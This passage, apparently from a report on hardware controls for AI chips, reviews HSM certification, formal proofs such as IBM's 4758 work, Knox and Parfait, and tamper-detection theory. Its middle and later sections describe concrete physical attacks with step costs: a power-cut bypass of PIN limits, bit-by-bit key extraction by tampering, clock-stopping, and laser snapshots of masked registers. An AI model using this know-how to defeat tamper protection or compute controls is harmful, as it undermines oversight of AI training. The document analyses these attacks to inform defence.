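The owner must also run the module in its approved mode. On the 4770, this means disabling a long list of settings, including one for raw RSA operations, which the 2026 signature forgery exploits. 808bits reports that a sales engineer at a large HSM maker estimated that over 90% of customers buy certified modules and then turn this mode off. This is only one person's estimate, but it suggests that many owners do not use the configuration the laboratory tested.

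A laboratory can validate a module's software without attacking it as freely as it attacks the enclosure. FIPS 140-1 had no rules for testing whether an attacker could break into the software with malformed messages. IBM had its own penetration team try this, and recommended that the highest level of the next edition include open-ended attacks on software by a team of experts. The HSM that Ledger's researchers took over in 2019 had a FIPS 140-2 certificate, although only at Level 3.

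Certification can introduce a flaw. 808bits describes a certified YubiKey that was weaker than the consumer version because of an error connected with the self-tests FIPS requires.

### How Common Criteria rates an attack

Evaluators under the Common Criteria, the international framework that also covered the Ingenico terminal, describe the attacker in more detail. For devices with protective enclosures, the current European method is *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Its six factors are the time an attack takes, the number of samples it requires, and the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the design, equipment, and window of opportunity.

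The evaluator scores each attack on every factor and adds up the scores. Harder attacks score higher, and the product must withstand every attack that scores below a chosen total. The scores in this example are invented.

| Factor | Tapping a PIN terminal with a paperclip | Probing a chip's wiring with a focused ion beam |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 5 |
| Expertise | 2 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 | 4 |
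| Samples | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | 1 | 7 |
| Opportunity | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 30 |

If the product must withstand attacks that score up to 20, it fails because of the paperclip attack. The ion beam attack would not count against the product, even if it always works.

An earlier version (2020) of the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* covers attacks on enclosures, switches and sensors separately, which makes it easier to see which part of a device is weakest. A regulator could also use it to hold AI chips to a stricter standard than payment terminals, by requiring resistance to attackers with more time and better equipment.

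But the scores are still experts' estimates for attacks they know about. If someone finds a cheaper attack, the product becomes less resistant but keeps the same certificate. The Ingenico had passed its evaluation before the Cambridge researchers tapped it. An evaluation of AI chips would also need to account for repeated attacks, because a state could spread the cost of developing an attack over thousands of chips.

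### Level 4 modules after September 2026

IBM's 4770 is a recent module with a Level 4 evaluation. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) names atsec as the laboratory and records an update in March 2025 that added newer hardware and firmware. The certificate was issued under FIPS 140-2 and had a sunset date of September 21, 2026.

*FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to historical status on that day, however strong the module. The 4770's certificate lapsed along with the 4769's because NIST had replaced that edition of the standard, not because anyone had broken into the module. NIST lets US agencies keep such modules in existing systems but not put them into new ones.

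Replacements have been slow to arrive. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reported in July that 285 modules were under active review for FIPS 140-3 and 234 more were in laboratory testing. It advised organisations whose new module was still awaiting validation either to adopt it early or to keep a historical one, and to record either choice as a risk.

The German manufacturer Utimaco is one of the companies promoting Level 4 under the new edition. Its *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes HSMs that are wrapped in tamper foil and erase their data when someone breaks in, and recommends them where the owner can't guarantee physical security. This is marketing material, so it is better evidence of demand for these devices than of how well they resist attack.

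A new certificate normally lasts five years, so the manufacturer has to return for another review. The standard changes more slowly. NIST said in 1994 that it would review FIPS 140-1 every five years, but the next two editions came out in 2001 and 2019.

Certification can also delay repairs. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, examined 854 records of FIPS 140-3 validations and found that only 23 covered either of two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Six of those 23 were for HSMs. The OpenSSL project released a version of its widely used cryptographic library with both algorithms in April 2025 and obtained its certificate about 19 months later.

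Post-quantum algorithms have become more urgent since researchers discovered weaknesses in older cryptography. Yet IBM's 2023 policy for the 4770 requires owners to disable the module's setting for these algorithms to stay in the approved mode. Until a laboratory has tested a newer configuration and NIST has approved it, an owner may have to choose between the certified configuration and the stronger algorithms.

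## What has been proved about the software and logic inside

To earn the 4758's Level 4 certificate, IBM had to prove mathematically that the start-up software protects the card's secrets. More than twenty years later, researchers at MIT proved similar results for small security devices, and their proofs cover the circuits as well as the program. These results come closer to what premise 5 requires than any others about such devices, but none of them covers the enclosure.

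### The card as a mathematical object

IBM's proof concerns Miniboot, the start-up code in layers 0 and 1 of the card's software. The operating system is layer 2, and the application is layer 3.

Each layer can have a different owner, and the owners may not trust one another. A bank that writes an application for layer 3 may suspect that the operating system's owner wants the bank's keys. The card's battery-backed memory therefore has a separate page for each layer's secrets.

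Smith and Austel describe the card at any moment by its configuration, which lists everything that affects security. In slightly simplified notation:

*C* = (*L*<sub>0</sub>, *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub>, *L*<sub>3</sub>, *t*, *h*)

Each *L*<sub>*N*</sub> records the layer's owner, its code, the contents of its page, and its status, such as "unowned" or "runnable". The entry *t* records whether anyone has tampered with the card, and *h* records which hardware has failed.

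A transition is a change from one configuration to another. Smith and Austel allow four causes: a command to Miniboot, a hardware failure, tampering, and the ordinary running of the software. A configuration is valid if the card can reach it from its factory state through a series of these transitions.

A security property has to hold in every valid configuration, and there may be too many to check one by one. Smith and colleagues note that a program whose flowchart has 100 boxes might have 100 configurations or 2^100. The proof therefore works like the earlier one about addition. It shows that the property holds when the card leaves the factory and that every permitted transition preserves it.

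### The "access to secrets" property

IBM set five goals for the card, and "access to secrets" is the most relevant to premise 3. The goal is for the card to keep a layer's secrets only while that layer's owner trusts the software those secrets depend on, and to prevent any other software from reading them during that time.

To state this exactly, Smith and Austel write env<sub>*N*</sub>(*C*) for the programs in layers 0 to *N* and their status. Suppose *A* owns layer *N*, and let *T*<sub>*A*</sub> be the set of environments that *A* trusts. Start from a valid configuration *C*<sub>0</sub> of an untampered card, before any program has used page *N*, and follow any series of permitted transitions. Let *C*<sub>*k*</sub> be the first configuration in which at least one of these is true:

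- someone has tampered with the card
- some layer from 0 to *N* cannot run
- env<sub>*N*</sub>(*C*<sub>*k*</sub>) ∉ *T*<sub>*A*</sub>, meaning that *A* does not trust the present software

Then page *N* is destroyed or back to its initial contents in *C*<sub>*k*</sub>. In every earlier configuration *C*<sub>*i*</sub>, only the programs in env<sub>*N*</sub>(*C*<sub>*i*</sub>) can directly access page *N*.

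Here is how this works for the bank's application in layer 3.

| Configuration | What has just happened | Does the bank trust layers 0 to 3? | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C*<sub>0</sub> | The bank installed its application | yes | initial contents |
| *C*<sub>1</sub> | The application created a signing key | yes | the key |
| *C*<sub>2</sub> | The supplier updated the operating system with the bank's approval | yes | the key |
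| *C*<sub>3</sub> | The supplier updated it again without approval | no | erased |

Before installing an update, Miniboot checks a signature against the bank's public key, which the card stores in layer 3, to decide whether the bank trusts the update. If the update replaces part of Miniboot, the old version has to erase page 3 before the new one takes over, because the bank cannot rely on software it distrusts to do the erasing.

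The property does not prevent an application from revealing its own key. IBM's banking software ran in layer 3 and was allowed to read page 3, so the Cambridge attack on that software did not violate the property.

### The hardware ratchet

A bug in the operating system could let an attacker read page 1, which holds the key the card uses to identify itself. IBM prevented this with a ratchet, a counter that runs independently of the main processor. Resetting the card sets the counter to zero and makes the processor start from the permanent code in layer 0. Each layer then raises the counter by one before handing control to the next. Software can raise the counter at any time, but only a reset can lower it.

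The hardware allows access to page *N* only while the counter is at most *N*, and changes to the stored software only while the counter is at most 1. In Smith and Austel's simplified account, these rules give the following permissions.

| Software running | Counter | Pages it can access | Can it change the stored software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent Miniboot | 0 | 0, 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| Updatable Miniboot | 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
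| Operating system | 2 | 2 and 3 | no |
| Application | 3 | 3 | no |

The main processor can still request a forbidden page, but the request never reaches the memory. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that a separate "guardian" processor controls these locks. An attacker who takes over the operating system can reset the card to lower the counter, but the reset also returns control to Miniboot.

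The ratchet makes it much easier to prove that the operating system cannot read page 1. IBM only had to show that Miniboot raises the counter correctly, and did not have to examine the operating system. The ratchet also lets the card confirm that the owner has replaced a faulty operating system, by signing a message with a key that the faulty version could never read.

### Where tampering enters the proof

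Smith and Austel's analysis "simply assumes that the physical tamper response works". They left the question of whether the card detects intruders to the laboratory's tests. In the model, tampering is a transition that destroys the contents of the battery-backed memory and records that tampering has happened. The tampering case of "access to secrets" therefore follows from the definition. Most of the proof work is in the other two cases, where Miniboot has to act.

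Smith and Austel could be certain only that, immediately after a tamper event, a card's secrets are no longer in the memory that held them. They had considered defining a tampered card as one that no longer has its secrets, but an attacker could load back secrets copied off the card beforehand, or load another card's secrets into the opened one.

The model also cannot predict how a card will behave after tampering, because the card's circuits and code determine which transitions are possible, and an intruder may have changed both. Smith and Austel therefore had to make many of their other properties conditional on the card being untampered. A model like this cannot support premise 4, because it would allow an opened AI chip to compute anything.

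Premises 1 and 2 amount to assuming that every real intrusion follows the model's tamper transition. If an intruder drills a hole too small for the mesh to detect, they can read the card's wires while the pages are still intact and the card has recorded no tampering. No transition in the model leads to that situation, so the theorem, though still true, no longer describes the card.

### The mechanical proof and its other assumptions

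FIPS 140-1 required a proof but did not require a computer to check it. Smith and colleagues nevertheless used ACL2, a theorem prover whose logic is based on the programming language Lisp. In retrospect, they thought a proof by hand would have been much easier. But people had designed the system by hand and already thought it looked correct, so Smith and colleagues feared that a handwritten proof would miss any mistakes the designers had missed.

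They also considered a model checker, a program that searches the reachable configurations for violations, but they were fairly confident in the design and did not expect to need counterexamples for debugging. They also thought a proof that others could check would give more assurance than a report that the search had found no violations.

The plan was to translate the software's flowcharts into a mathematical model, state the security properties, and run the prover. But the engineers had to rework both the flowcharts and the model many times, until the two were nearly identical. They had to add power cuts, memory failures and tampering to flowcharts meant to describe only software.

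Interrupted updates also made the proof harder. If the power fails while the card is replacing its operating system, the card is left with a half-written program until Miniboot cleans it up at the next start. The engineers therefore had to prove that the card reaches a good state before anyone or anything, including a hostile program on the card, can detect the bad one.

The verification succeeded. Smith and colleagues report that it uncovered many unnecessary tests in the software, but they don't mention any security flaw or say how many hours the verification took.

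Besides the tamper response, the argument that only a layer's owner can command the card relies on several assumptions:

- The mathematical problems behind the cryptography are hard to solve.
- The keys are really random.
- The owners of private keys keep them secret.
- The permanent part of Miniboot does not leak its keys.
- Miniboot carries out the cryptographic calculations and protocols correctly.

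ACL2 checked a model of Miniboot, so Smith and Austel had to assume that the code matched the model. IBM had to document separately how the two corresponded. The model was also too abstract to represent badly formatted commands, so IBM dealt with those in a separate analysis of the code. Ledger's researchers later used this kind of input to take over another HSM.

Attestation also requires anyone who checks a signature from Miniboot to trust the factory's signing key and every version of Miniboot the card has ever run. Each version signs the next version's public key, so a single bad version could have signed a false key. Smith and Austel argue that no scheme based on secret keys could require much less trust.

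### Knox and the wires of a device

*Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) covers the circuits as well as the software. Its framework, Knox, takes the device's program and its circuit design, written in the hardware language Verilog, and compares the behaviour of the device's wires with a short specification. The threat model lets an attacker set every input wire and read every output wire at each tick of the device's clock. Someone who has hacked the computer the device is plugged into has at most this much control.

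One of their devices stores a secret behind a PIN. The simplest version of its specification has two operations. "Store" saves a secret and a PIN. "Retrieve" returns the secret if the PIN is right, and otherwise adds one to a count of wrong guesses. A right guess resets the count to zero, but once the count reaches ten, the device refuses further guesses. A thief who doesn't know a four-digit PIN therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it.

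A device is an information-preserving refinement of its specification if it gives the specified answers to anyone who follows its communication rules, and if its wires reveal no more than the specification allows, no matter what signals an attacker sends.

The second condition can be stated precisely by comparing two closed boxes with identical wires. One contains the real device. The other contains a perfect copy of the specification and a program, called an emulator, that produces the signals on the output wires. The emulator has no access to the secret or the PIN and can only use "store" and "retrieve", like any other user. If some emulator makes the boxes impossible to tell apart, the real device's wires leak nothing beyond what the specification reveals, because the emulator produced the same signals with only that information. Cryptographers use the same idea to define zero-knowledge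 proofs.

If the PIN is 1234 and the device compares a guess one digit at a time, stopping at the first mistake, it will reject 9999 sooner than 1299. The specification gives the emulator only the result that both guesses are wrong, so no emulator can reproduce the correct delay for each guess, and the proof fails.

Knox also caught a subtler bug during development. The device cleared its count of wrong guesses after a right guess, but took slightly longer to raise the count after a wrong one. An attacker could cut the power between those two moments, before a wrong guess was counted.

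| | Count after a right guess | Count after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Real device, power cut between the two moments | 0 | 4 |
| Specification, if the emulator passes on the guess | 0 | 5 |
| Specification, if the emulator ignores the guess | 4 | 4 |

Neither choice matches the real device in both columns, so again there is no emulator.

An attacker could use this bug to get around the limit on guesses by making nine ordinary guesses, then trying every remaining PIN and cutting the power each time. One of these is the right PIN, which resets the count. The attacker can't tell which one it was, but can now make nine more ordinary guesses. For a four-digit PIN, this takes at most about 5.6 million power cuts. At ten a second (an invented figure), the attack would take less than a week. The flawed code gave correct answers and survived power cuts without corrupting its data, so ordinary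 tests could easily have missed the problem.

Athalye and colleagues verified three devices. The sizes are in lines of code, and the specifications leave out the definitions of standard algorithms.

| Device | Specification | Circuit | Program | Proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIN-protected backup | 32 | 2,670 | 190 | 470 | 217 minutes |
| Password hasher | 5 | 3,020 | 240 | 650 | 78 minutes |
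| One-time login codes | 10 | 2,950 | 360 | 830 | 52 minutes |

Verification of the password hasher showed that its timing revealed whether the device had performed an odd or even number of operations. This is a minor leak, but the specification did not allow it.

Athalye and colleagues exclude both physical attacks and leaks through power consumption, temperature and electromagnetic radiation. Their definition does not cover devices with true random number generators, although Zhao (2024) proposed an extension that does. Knox could not handle the complicated arithmetic of public-key signatures, which attestation normally uses.

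### Parfait and larger devices

Knox analyses a whole device at once, which becomes too difficult as the program grows. *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the proof into stages. Its framework, Parfait, uses five descriptions of the same device: the specification, a program in a language designed for proofs, the same program in C, its assembly code, and the complete circuit with the program stored inside. The paper proves that information-preserving refinement is transitive, so if each description refines the one before it, the circuit refines the specification.

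Parfait covers timing only in its last stage, when it compares the assembly code with the circuit. Athalye explains in a doctoral thesis that timing leaks can come from the program, the compiler, the processor or interactions between them, so analysing the program alone could miss some.

The researchers verified a device that signs certificates and another that hashes passwords, each on two processors. With the larger processor, Ibex, the signing device has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of Verilog, and its specification is 40 lines long. The proof for the signing software is 500 lines long. Checking the circuit took a computer about 80 hours with Ibex and about 100 hours with the smaller processor, which needs more clock cycles to produce a signature.

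Once the framework existed, writing and verifying the password software took two hours. Moving to the second processor also took two hours and needed only ten new lines of proof. These figures exclude the much larger effort of building Parfait and the first device.

The verified signing device produces only 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial devices, mainly because the verified compiler generates less efficient code.

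Parfait's proofs also rely on several tools being correct. Computers checked the proofs of the individual stages, but the researchers connected them with an argument on paper. One of the two compilers has only a partial proof, also on paper. The method does not yet extend to the fast, complex processors that Intel and AMD make.

A proof of this kind might be feasible for part of a restricted AI chip. The guarantee processor in the flexHEG design must check licences and count operations, and a small circuit might do both. But the processor must also encrypt hundreds of gigabytes a second, and the AI chip beside it has tens of billions of transistors.

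The user of the Parfait signing device supplies its private key during setup and so could keep a copy. An AI chip would instead have to generate its own key from random numbers, so that its owner could not put a copy in an unrestricted machine.

Athalye and colleagues exclude the same physical attacks as before. Ibex comes from OpenTitan, the project whose alert handler Chypnosis defeated. Parfait describes a circuit by what changes at each clock tick, but Chypnosis stops the clock. No sequence of signals on the device's input wires corresponds to the attack, so a device with a complete Parfait proof could still be vulnerable to it.

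### What AI theorem provers change

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The question, open in the theory of computation since the late 1970s, was whether certain quantities that are easy to define take an impractical number of additions and multiplications to calculate. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

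Proofs about hardware are usually difficult because they are long and detailed, not because they need a deep new idea, so proving VP ≠ VNP is only indirect evidence that an AI can write them. But an AI that can write a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture can probably do much of the work that took IBM's engineers so long, and could make it practical to verify faster processors than Ibex.

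The developer does not have to trust the AI, because a checker rejects any invalid step. Most of a developer's proof in Knox already does not need to be trusted, including the hints that guide Knox's search. A wrong hint can make the proof fail, but it cannot make a faulty device pass.

The emulator is an exception. Suppose a device leaks its private RSA key. An emulator with unlimited time could calculate that key from the public key and then imitate the leak perfectly, so the faulty device would pass. The Knox researchers therefore read each emulator to make sure it did not do this. Their emulators were simple enough to check by reading, but AI-written ones might be long and hard to follow. The researchers suggest extending Knox to also check how much computation an emulator uses.

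People still have to decide what to prove. The signing device's 40-line specification is short enough for an expert to read closely. A rule separating forbidden AI training from permitted training would be much harder to write down, and a mistake in it would lead to a valid proof of the wrong property.

Better provers also can't confirm the physical assumption that tampering always erases the keys. An AI can work out everything that follows from that assumption, but someone has to examine the hardware to find out whether it holds for a particular mesh and erasing circuit.

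### The cryptographic assumption

At one step, IBM's proof relies on secure cryptography to show that when Miniboot accepts a command carrying the bank's signature, the bank signed it. If an attacker can forge the signature, this conclusion is false and the attacker can install software in the bank's name.

The Parfait proof shows that the device calculates signatures correctly and reveals nothing except those signatures. But the specification allows anyone to see the signatures, so the device would still meet the specification if an attacker could work out the private key from them.

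The Parfait device uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, and Petersson's review suggested that the weakness found by Anthropic and OpenAI concerns cryptography of this type. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated December 5, 2026, the companies say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. While the details are secret, the owner of a verified device cannot tell whether the assumption behind its signatures still holds.

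Proving the assumption would require a major advance in mathematics. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then an efficient method exists for forging signatures in any scheme of this kind. A proof that a scheme is secure would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which was still an open question on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. VP ≠ VNP is a related result but does not settle whether P = NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because a particular scheme could still be easy to break for most keys.

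Designers can instead make the signature algorithm replaceable. The Parfait devices keep their programs in permanent memory, so changing the algorithm means replacing the device. A device that accepts updates would need a proof like IBM's that only authorised people can install them, and IBM's proof relies on signatures to identify those people. The owner would therefore have to install the new algorithm before anyone can forge the old algorithm's signatures.

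## Whether detection of every physical attack can be proved

IBM's proof about the 4758 assumed that the tamper response works, and the MIT proofs about newer devices did not cover physical attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that a device detects every attack that physics allows. Cryptographers have proved several theorems about tampering, but all of them assume limits on what the attacker can do.

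### What the theorem would state

A tamper-detection theorem would bound the chance that an attacker reads a key before the device has erased it. For every attacker *a* in a stated class,

Pr[ *t*<sub>read</sub>(*a*) < *t*<sub>erased</sub>(*a*) ] ≤ *ε*

Here *t*<sub>read</sub>(*a*) is when the attacker can first read a key, and *t*<sub>erased</sub>(*a*) is when nothing readable remains. Each time is infinite if its event never happens. A restricted AI chip would need a second theorem of the same form, showing that the chip disables itself before an attacker can change the checking logic.

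To prove that a module detects every physical attack, a prover first has to define the class of attackers, including their tools, the smallest hole they can use, the temperatures they can reach and the time they have. The definition should also allow for practice, because an attacker who has already ruined 40 modules knows where the mesh lines run. A prover can work with a class such as attackers whose drills are at least 0.3 millimetres wide. A class limited only by the laws of physics is much harder to use, because nobody has a list of what those attackers could do.

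The prover also needs a mathematical model of how the device physically responds to each action. It would cover the resistance of the mesh, the flow of heat and the decay of the memory. The model's parameters come from measurements, and its error needs a known limit. Tegmark and Omohundro include this among their challenge problems, and suggest approximating any physical system as a computation and then bounding the approximation error.

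The last ingredient is the bound *ε*. Suppose a sensor's alarm threshold is 7.5 standard deviations from the average reading, and every intrusion in the class shifts the reading by at least 12. The sensor misses an intrusion only if noise cancels at least 4.5 of those 12. The chance of that is about 3 in a million per reading, but only if the attacker cannot influence the noise. Omohundro distinguishes random events that an adversary can't affect from apparently random ones that they can. An attacker who could increase the noise with radio interference would have a better chance of escaping detection.

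How small *ε* has to be depends on what the attacker wants. If an owner attacks 100,000 chips and *ε* is one in a million, the chance of opening at least one is at most 10%. That may be too high if one chip can reveal a secret that all of them share. A regulator who cares only about large training runs could accept an *ε* of one in a thousand, since the owner would end up with about 100 unrestricted chips, far too few to train a large model.

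A proof can cover infinitely many attacks without simulating any of them. Suppose an attacker chills a module whose sensor triggers erasure at −38°C but lags one second behind the memory. Suppose also that heat leaves the memory only through the resin, so that its temperature approaches the outside temperature *T*<sub>out</sub> according to

*T*(*s*) = *T*<sub>out</sub> + (−38 − *T*<sub>out</sub>) × e<sup>−*s*/100</sup>

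where *s* is the number of seconds after the memory reaches −38°C, and the 100 is an invented figure. No coolant is colder than absolute zero, −273°C. Even at that temperature, the memory would cool by only 2.3°C during the one-second lag. A memory that erases reliably at −41°C is therefore safe against every coolant, including any that nobody has tried.

However, the metal wires in the data cable also conduct heat, and an attacker can make the memory cool faster by grinding away some resin. Physics limits how cold a coolant can be, but an engineer has to examine the device to find every path heat can take.

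### A secret that attackers can alter but not read

*Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security* (Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues, 2004) studies attackers who cannot read a device's secret memory but can alter it and watch what the device does next. This can be enough to find the key. Suppose a device signs messages with the 4-bit key 1011. The attacker forces the first bit to 1 and asks for a signature. The signature is valid, so the bit was already 1. Forcing the second bit to 1 produces an invalid signature, so that bit was 0, and the attacker changes it back. Testing each bit this way reveals the key in four tests, and a 256-bit key in 256 tests.

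The manufacturer could try to prevent this attack by signing the key at the factory and having the device check that signature before each use. If the check fails, the device must destroy the key, because a refusal to work would give the attacker the same information as an invalid signature. Each test of a random bit then has an even chance of ending the attack, so an attacker has about a one in a million chance of getting through 20 tests.

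Gennaro and colleagues allowed much more general tampering, in which the attacker applies any efficiently computable function to the secret memory. They proved that no general protection is possible unless the device can destroy itself and contains something the attacker cannot alter. For devices that meet both conditions, they showed how to protect common tasks such as encryption and signing.

A counting argument shows how self-destruction limits what an attacker can learn by tampering. If nobody can forge the manufacturer's signature, each attempt at tampering either leaves the secret unchanged or destroys it. After *q* attempts, the attacker knows only which attempt destroyed the secret, if any did. There are *q* + 1 possibilities, so tampering reveals at most log<sub>2</sub>(*q* + 1) bits. A million attempts would reveal at most about 20 bits of a 256-bit key.

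The theorem makes the engineers' task smaller. They have to stop an attacker from reading the secret and from altering the checking circuit or the manufacturer's public key, but they don't have to stop the attacker from altering the secret. The theorem assumes these protections, which the mesh, the sensors and the erasing circuit would have to provide on a real device.

### Circuits that erase themselves

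*Private Circuits II* (Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2006) drops the assumption that some of the wiring is safe. The attacker can change the value on any wire, including those that detect tampering, and can therefore defeat an ordinary alarm by holding its wire at "no tampering" and then doing anything else.

They therefore encoded the data so that it could also signal tampering. In their simpler design, two wires carry each bit. The pair 01 means 0, 10 means 1, and 00 means that someone has tampered. If the attacker can only force wires to 0, there are four cases.

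| Pair | Attacker forces the first wire to 0 | Attacker forces the second wire to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 01, meaning 0 | no change | 00, alarm |
| 10, meaning 1 | 00, alarm | no change |

The attacker cannot turn one valid pair into the other. Every gate that receives 00 also outputs 00, and a final stage spreads the 00 to every pair on the way to the memory. A single 00 anywhere therefore acts as an alarm that erases all the data, and there is no separate alarm wire to disable.

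But an attacker who forces the second wire to 0 and sees no alarm learns that the bit was 1. To prevent this, the circuit first splits each bit into random shares and chooses new shares in every clock cycle. One share reveals nothing about the bit, and to learn it the attacker has to test all the shares, each time risking an alarm. If each test has an even chance of raising the alarm, an attacker facing 40 shares would succeed about once in a trillion attempts.

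Ishai and colleagues proved that an efficient procedure can convert any circuit into one that does the same job and protects against an attacker who forces any number of its wires to 0. Except with negligible probability, the attacker learns nothing they could not have learned from the original circuit's ordinary inputs and outputs. The MIT group later used the same kind of definition for Knox, with an emulator in place of the simulator.

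A second theorem covers attackers who can also force wires to 1 or flip them. Two changes would now turn 01 into 10, so the circuit needs a longer code. If the attacker can change at most *t* new wires per clock cycle, each bit uses 2*kt* wires, all 0 or all 1, where *k* sets the level of security. With *t* = 10 and *k* = 40, a bit uses 800 wires, and an attacker would need at least 40 cycles to change half of them. The random shares keep changing during that time, so the wires almost certainly carry a mixture of zeros and ones, which raises the alarm. The changes can be permanent, so over many cycles the attacker may alter every wire in the circuit.

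The cost is high. A circuit with 10,000 wires would need 8 million, before counting the extra wires for the shares.

Later theorems cover other attackers. In the second theorem of Ishai and colleagues, the share of wires the attacker may tamper with shrinks as the circuit grows. *Securing Circuits Against Constant-Rate Tampering*, by Dachman-Soled and Kalai, makes that share a constant fraction for circuits of any size. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation*, by Genkin, Ishai and colleagues (2014), lets the attacker alter every wire at once, but only by adding a value fixed in advance.

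Such theorems classify attacks by their effect on the circuit, not by the tool. Ishai and colleagues wanted to cover every physical method that can flip a wire's value, whether it uses a needle, a laser or radiation. Such a theorem also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as their effects stay within the theorem's limits. This is an advantage over adding one sensor for each known attack.

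### Attackers whom no circuit can resist

Any security proof must assume some limit on the attacker. Ishai and colleagues explain that no general method can protect every circuit against someone who reads all its wires at the same time. This follows from a 2001 theorem that no method can obfuscate every program, which would mean rewriting it so that its text reveals no more than its outputs do. The theorem applies to circuits because an attacker who sees every wire of a running circuit has, in effect, the whole text of its program.

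An attacker who can add wires is equally hard to resist, because they could connect every memory cell to the output. Ishai and colleagues therefore assume that the layout of the circuit and its basic gates stay intact. A focused ion beam violates that assumption because it can cut and join wires inside a chip.

None of this rules out Tegmark and Omohundro's goal, which is for the device to detect an attacker before anyone can read or rewire everything. But the theorems about circuits can't establish that the detection works, because they assume that something already limits what the attacker can do. The enclosure has to impose those limits, and whether it does depends on how well its resin and metal hold up against tools such as drills.

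Ishai and colleagues foresaw that an attacker might also slow or stop the clock, which would allow any number of changes within one cycle. They proposed memory that loses its contents unless the circuit regularly refreshes it. The Chypnosis attack stops the clock and supplies just enough voltage to keep the data. Nobody appears to have tried it on a circuit of this design, but the theorem would not apply if the circuit's memory stayed readable while the clock was stopped.

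### More probes than the proofs allowed for

Cryptographers have also proved that chips can withstand attackers who measure wires without changing them. The usual defence is masking, which splits each secret bit into random shares whose XOR is the original bit. For example, a chip might store the bit 1 as the shares 0, 1 and 0. Any two shares look like random bits, so an attacker with two probes learns nothing about the original bit. *Private Circuits* (Ishai, Sahai and Wagner, 2003) introduced the model behind these proofs. In this model, the attacker can observe at most *t* wires in each clock cycle, so the chip needs at least *t* + 1 shares for each secret bit.

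The limit seemed realistic because probing needles are expensive and take up space, and the best commercial probing station in 2020 had only eight. But *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) showed how to read every register on a chip at once.

The attacker varies the chip's supply voltage slightly at a known frequency while scanning the back of the silicon with a laser. Only transistors that are switched on reflect light that varies at the same frequency, so the image shows whether each register holds a one or a zero. The attacker stops the clock, or waits for a moment when the registers do not change, and scans the chip once. Fresh random shares give no protection, because the attacker reads all the shares of a bit together.

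The researchers extracted complete keys from masked encryption circuits on an FPGA. When they did not know which registers held the key, they took microscope pictures in successive clock cycles and had a program search for a key consistent with all the pictures. They estimated the cost of the attack from the $300 an hour that laboratories charged for the microscope and its operator.

| Number of shares | Does the attacker know where the registers are? | Scanning time | Estimated cost |
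|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | 65 minutes | $325 |
| 5 | yes | 108 minutes | $540 |
| 2 | no | 24 hours | $7,200 |

Each extra share multiplies the number of noisy power measurements an attacker needs, but two extra shares added 43 minutes and $215 to the laser attack.

The attack did not refute any theorem, because the theorems are about attackers with a limited number of probes, and Krachenfels and colleagues say that their attack fits only partly within that framework. They also worked on a bare chip, mounted upside down on a special circuit board, and controlled its power supply. An intact enclosure would have kept them away from both the chip and its power supply. Masking still makes cheaper attacks much harder, and banking cards have used it for many years.

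Krachenfels and colleagues argue that the model still needs revision, because it measures the difficulty of an attack by the number of probes. The difficulty of a laser attack depends on the area the laser can cover and the detail it can resolve. Engineers who look for faults in chips had already published the technique, but designers of masked circuits had not treated it as a threat. Ordinary light sensors on the chip would not have detected the laser, since silicon sensors do not respond to its wavelength.

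Ishai, Sahai and Wagner had already warned of this "risk of the unknown" in 2003, because nobody could predict which new ways of measuring a chip people would discover. Their theorem covers unknown tools that observe a few wires, but not one that observes them all. Anyone who defines the attacker class for an AI chip's enclosure must make a similar judgement about future tools.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

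Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people should rely only on technology with a safety proof. Gödel's completeness theorem establishes that if a statement holds in every situation that satisfies a set of axioms, the axioms prove it. From this theorem and the fact that computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find and use.

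The central step is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, because a computer could in principle check the property in every state. The completed checks would either prove the property or identify a state that violates it. But a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. The 4758's 8.5 kilobytes of protected memory alone have 2^69,632 possible contents, too many to check one by one, and a shorter proof often exists but not always. The property may still be true even if people have searched for a proof and failed, and in that case even the most capable AI would have no violation to exploit.

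A physical device adds a different difficulty, because its axioms rarely describe it completely. Suppose an engineer starts with two axioms:

- The mesh detects every hole at least 300 micrometres wide.
- Nobody can read the key without making a hole.

The two axioms are not enough to prove that the device detects everyone who reads the key. By the completeness theorem, some situation therefore satisfies both axioms and violates the property, for instance one in which an intruder reads the key through a 50-micrometre hole. That situation may be impossible with the real device, perhaps because no probe that thin can get through the resin. The lack of a proof from these axioms therefore does not show that an attack exists.

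The engineer can complete the proof by adding a third axiom, that a hole narrower than 300 micrometres is useless to an attacker. The proof would pass a computer check, but the device's security would depend on whether the new axiom is true. IBM had to negotiate this kind of question with its laboratory and NIST.

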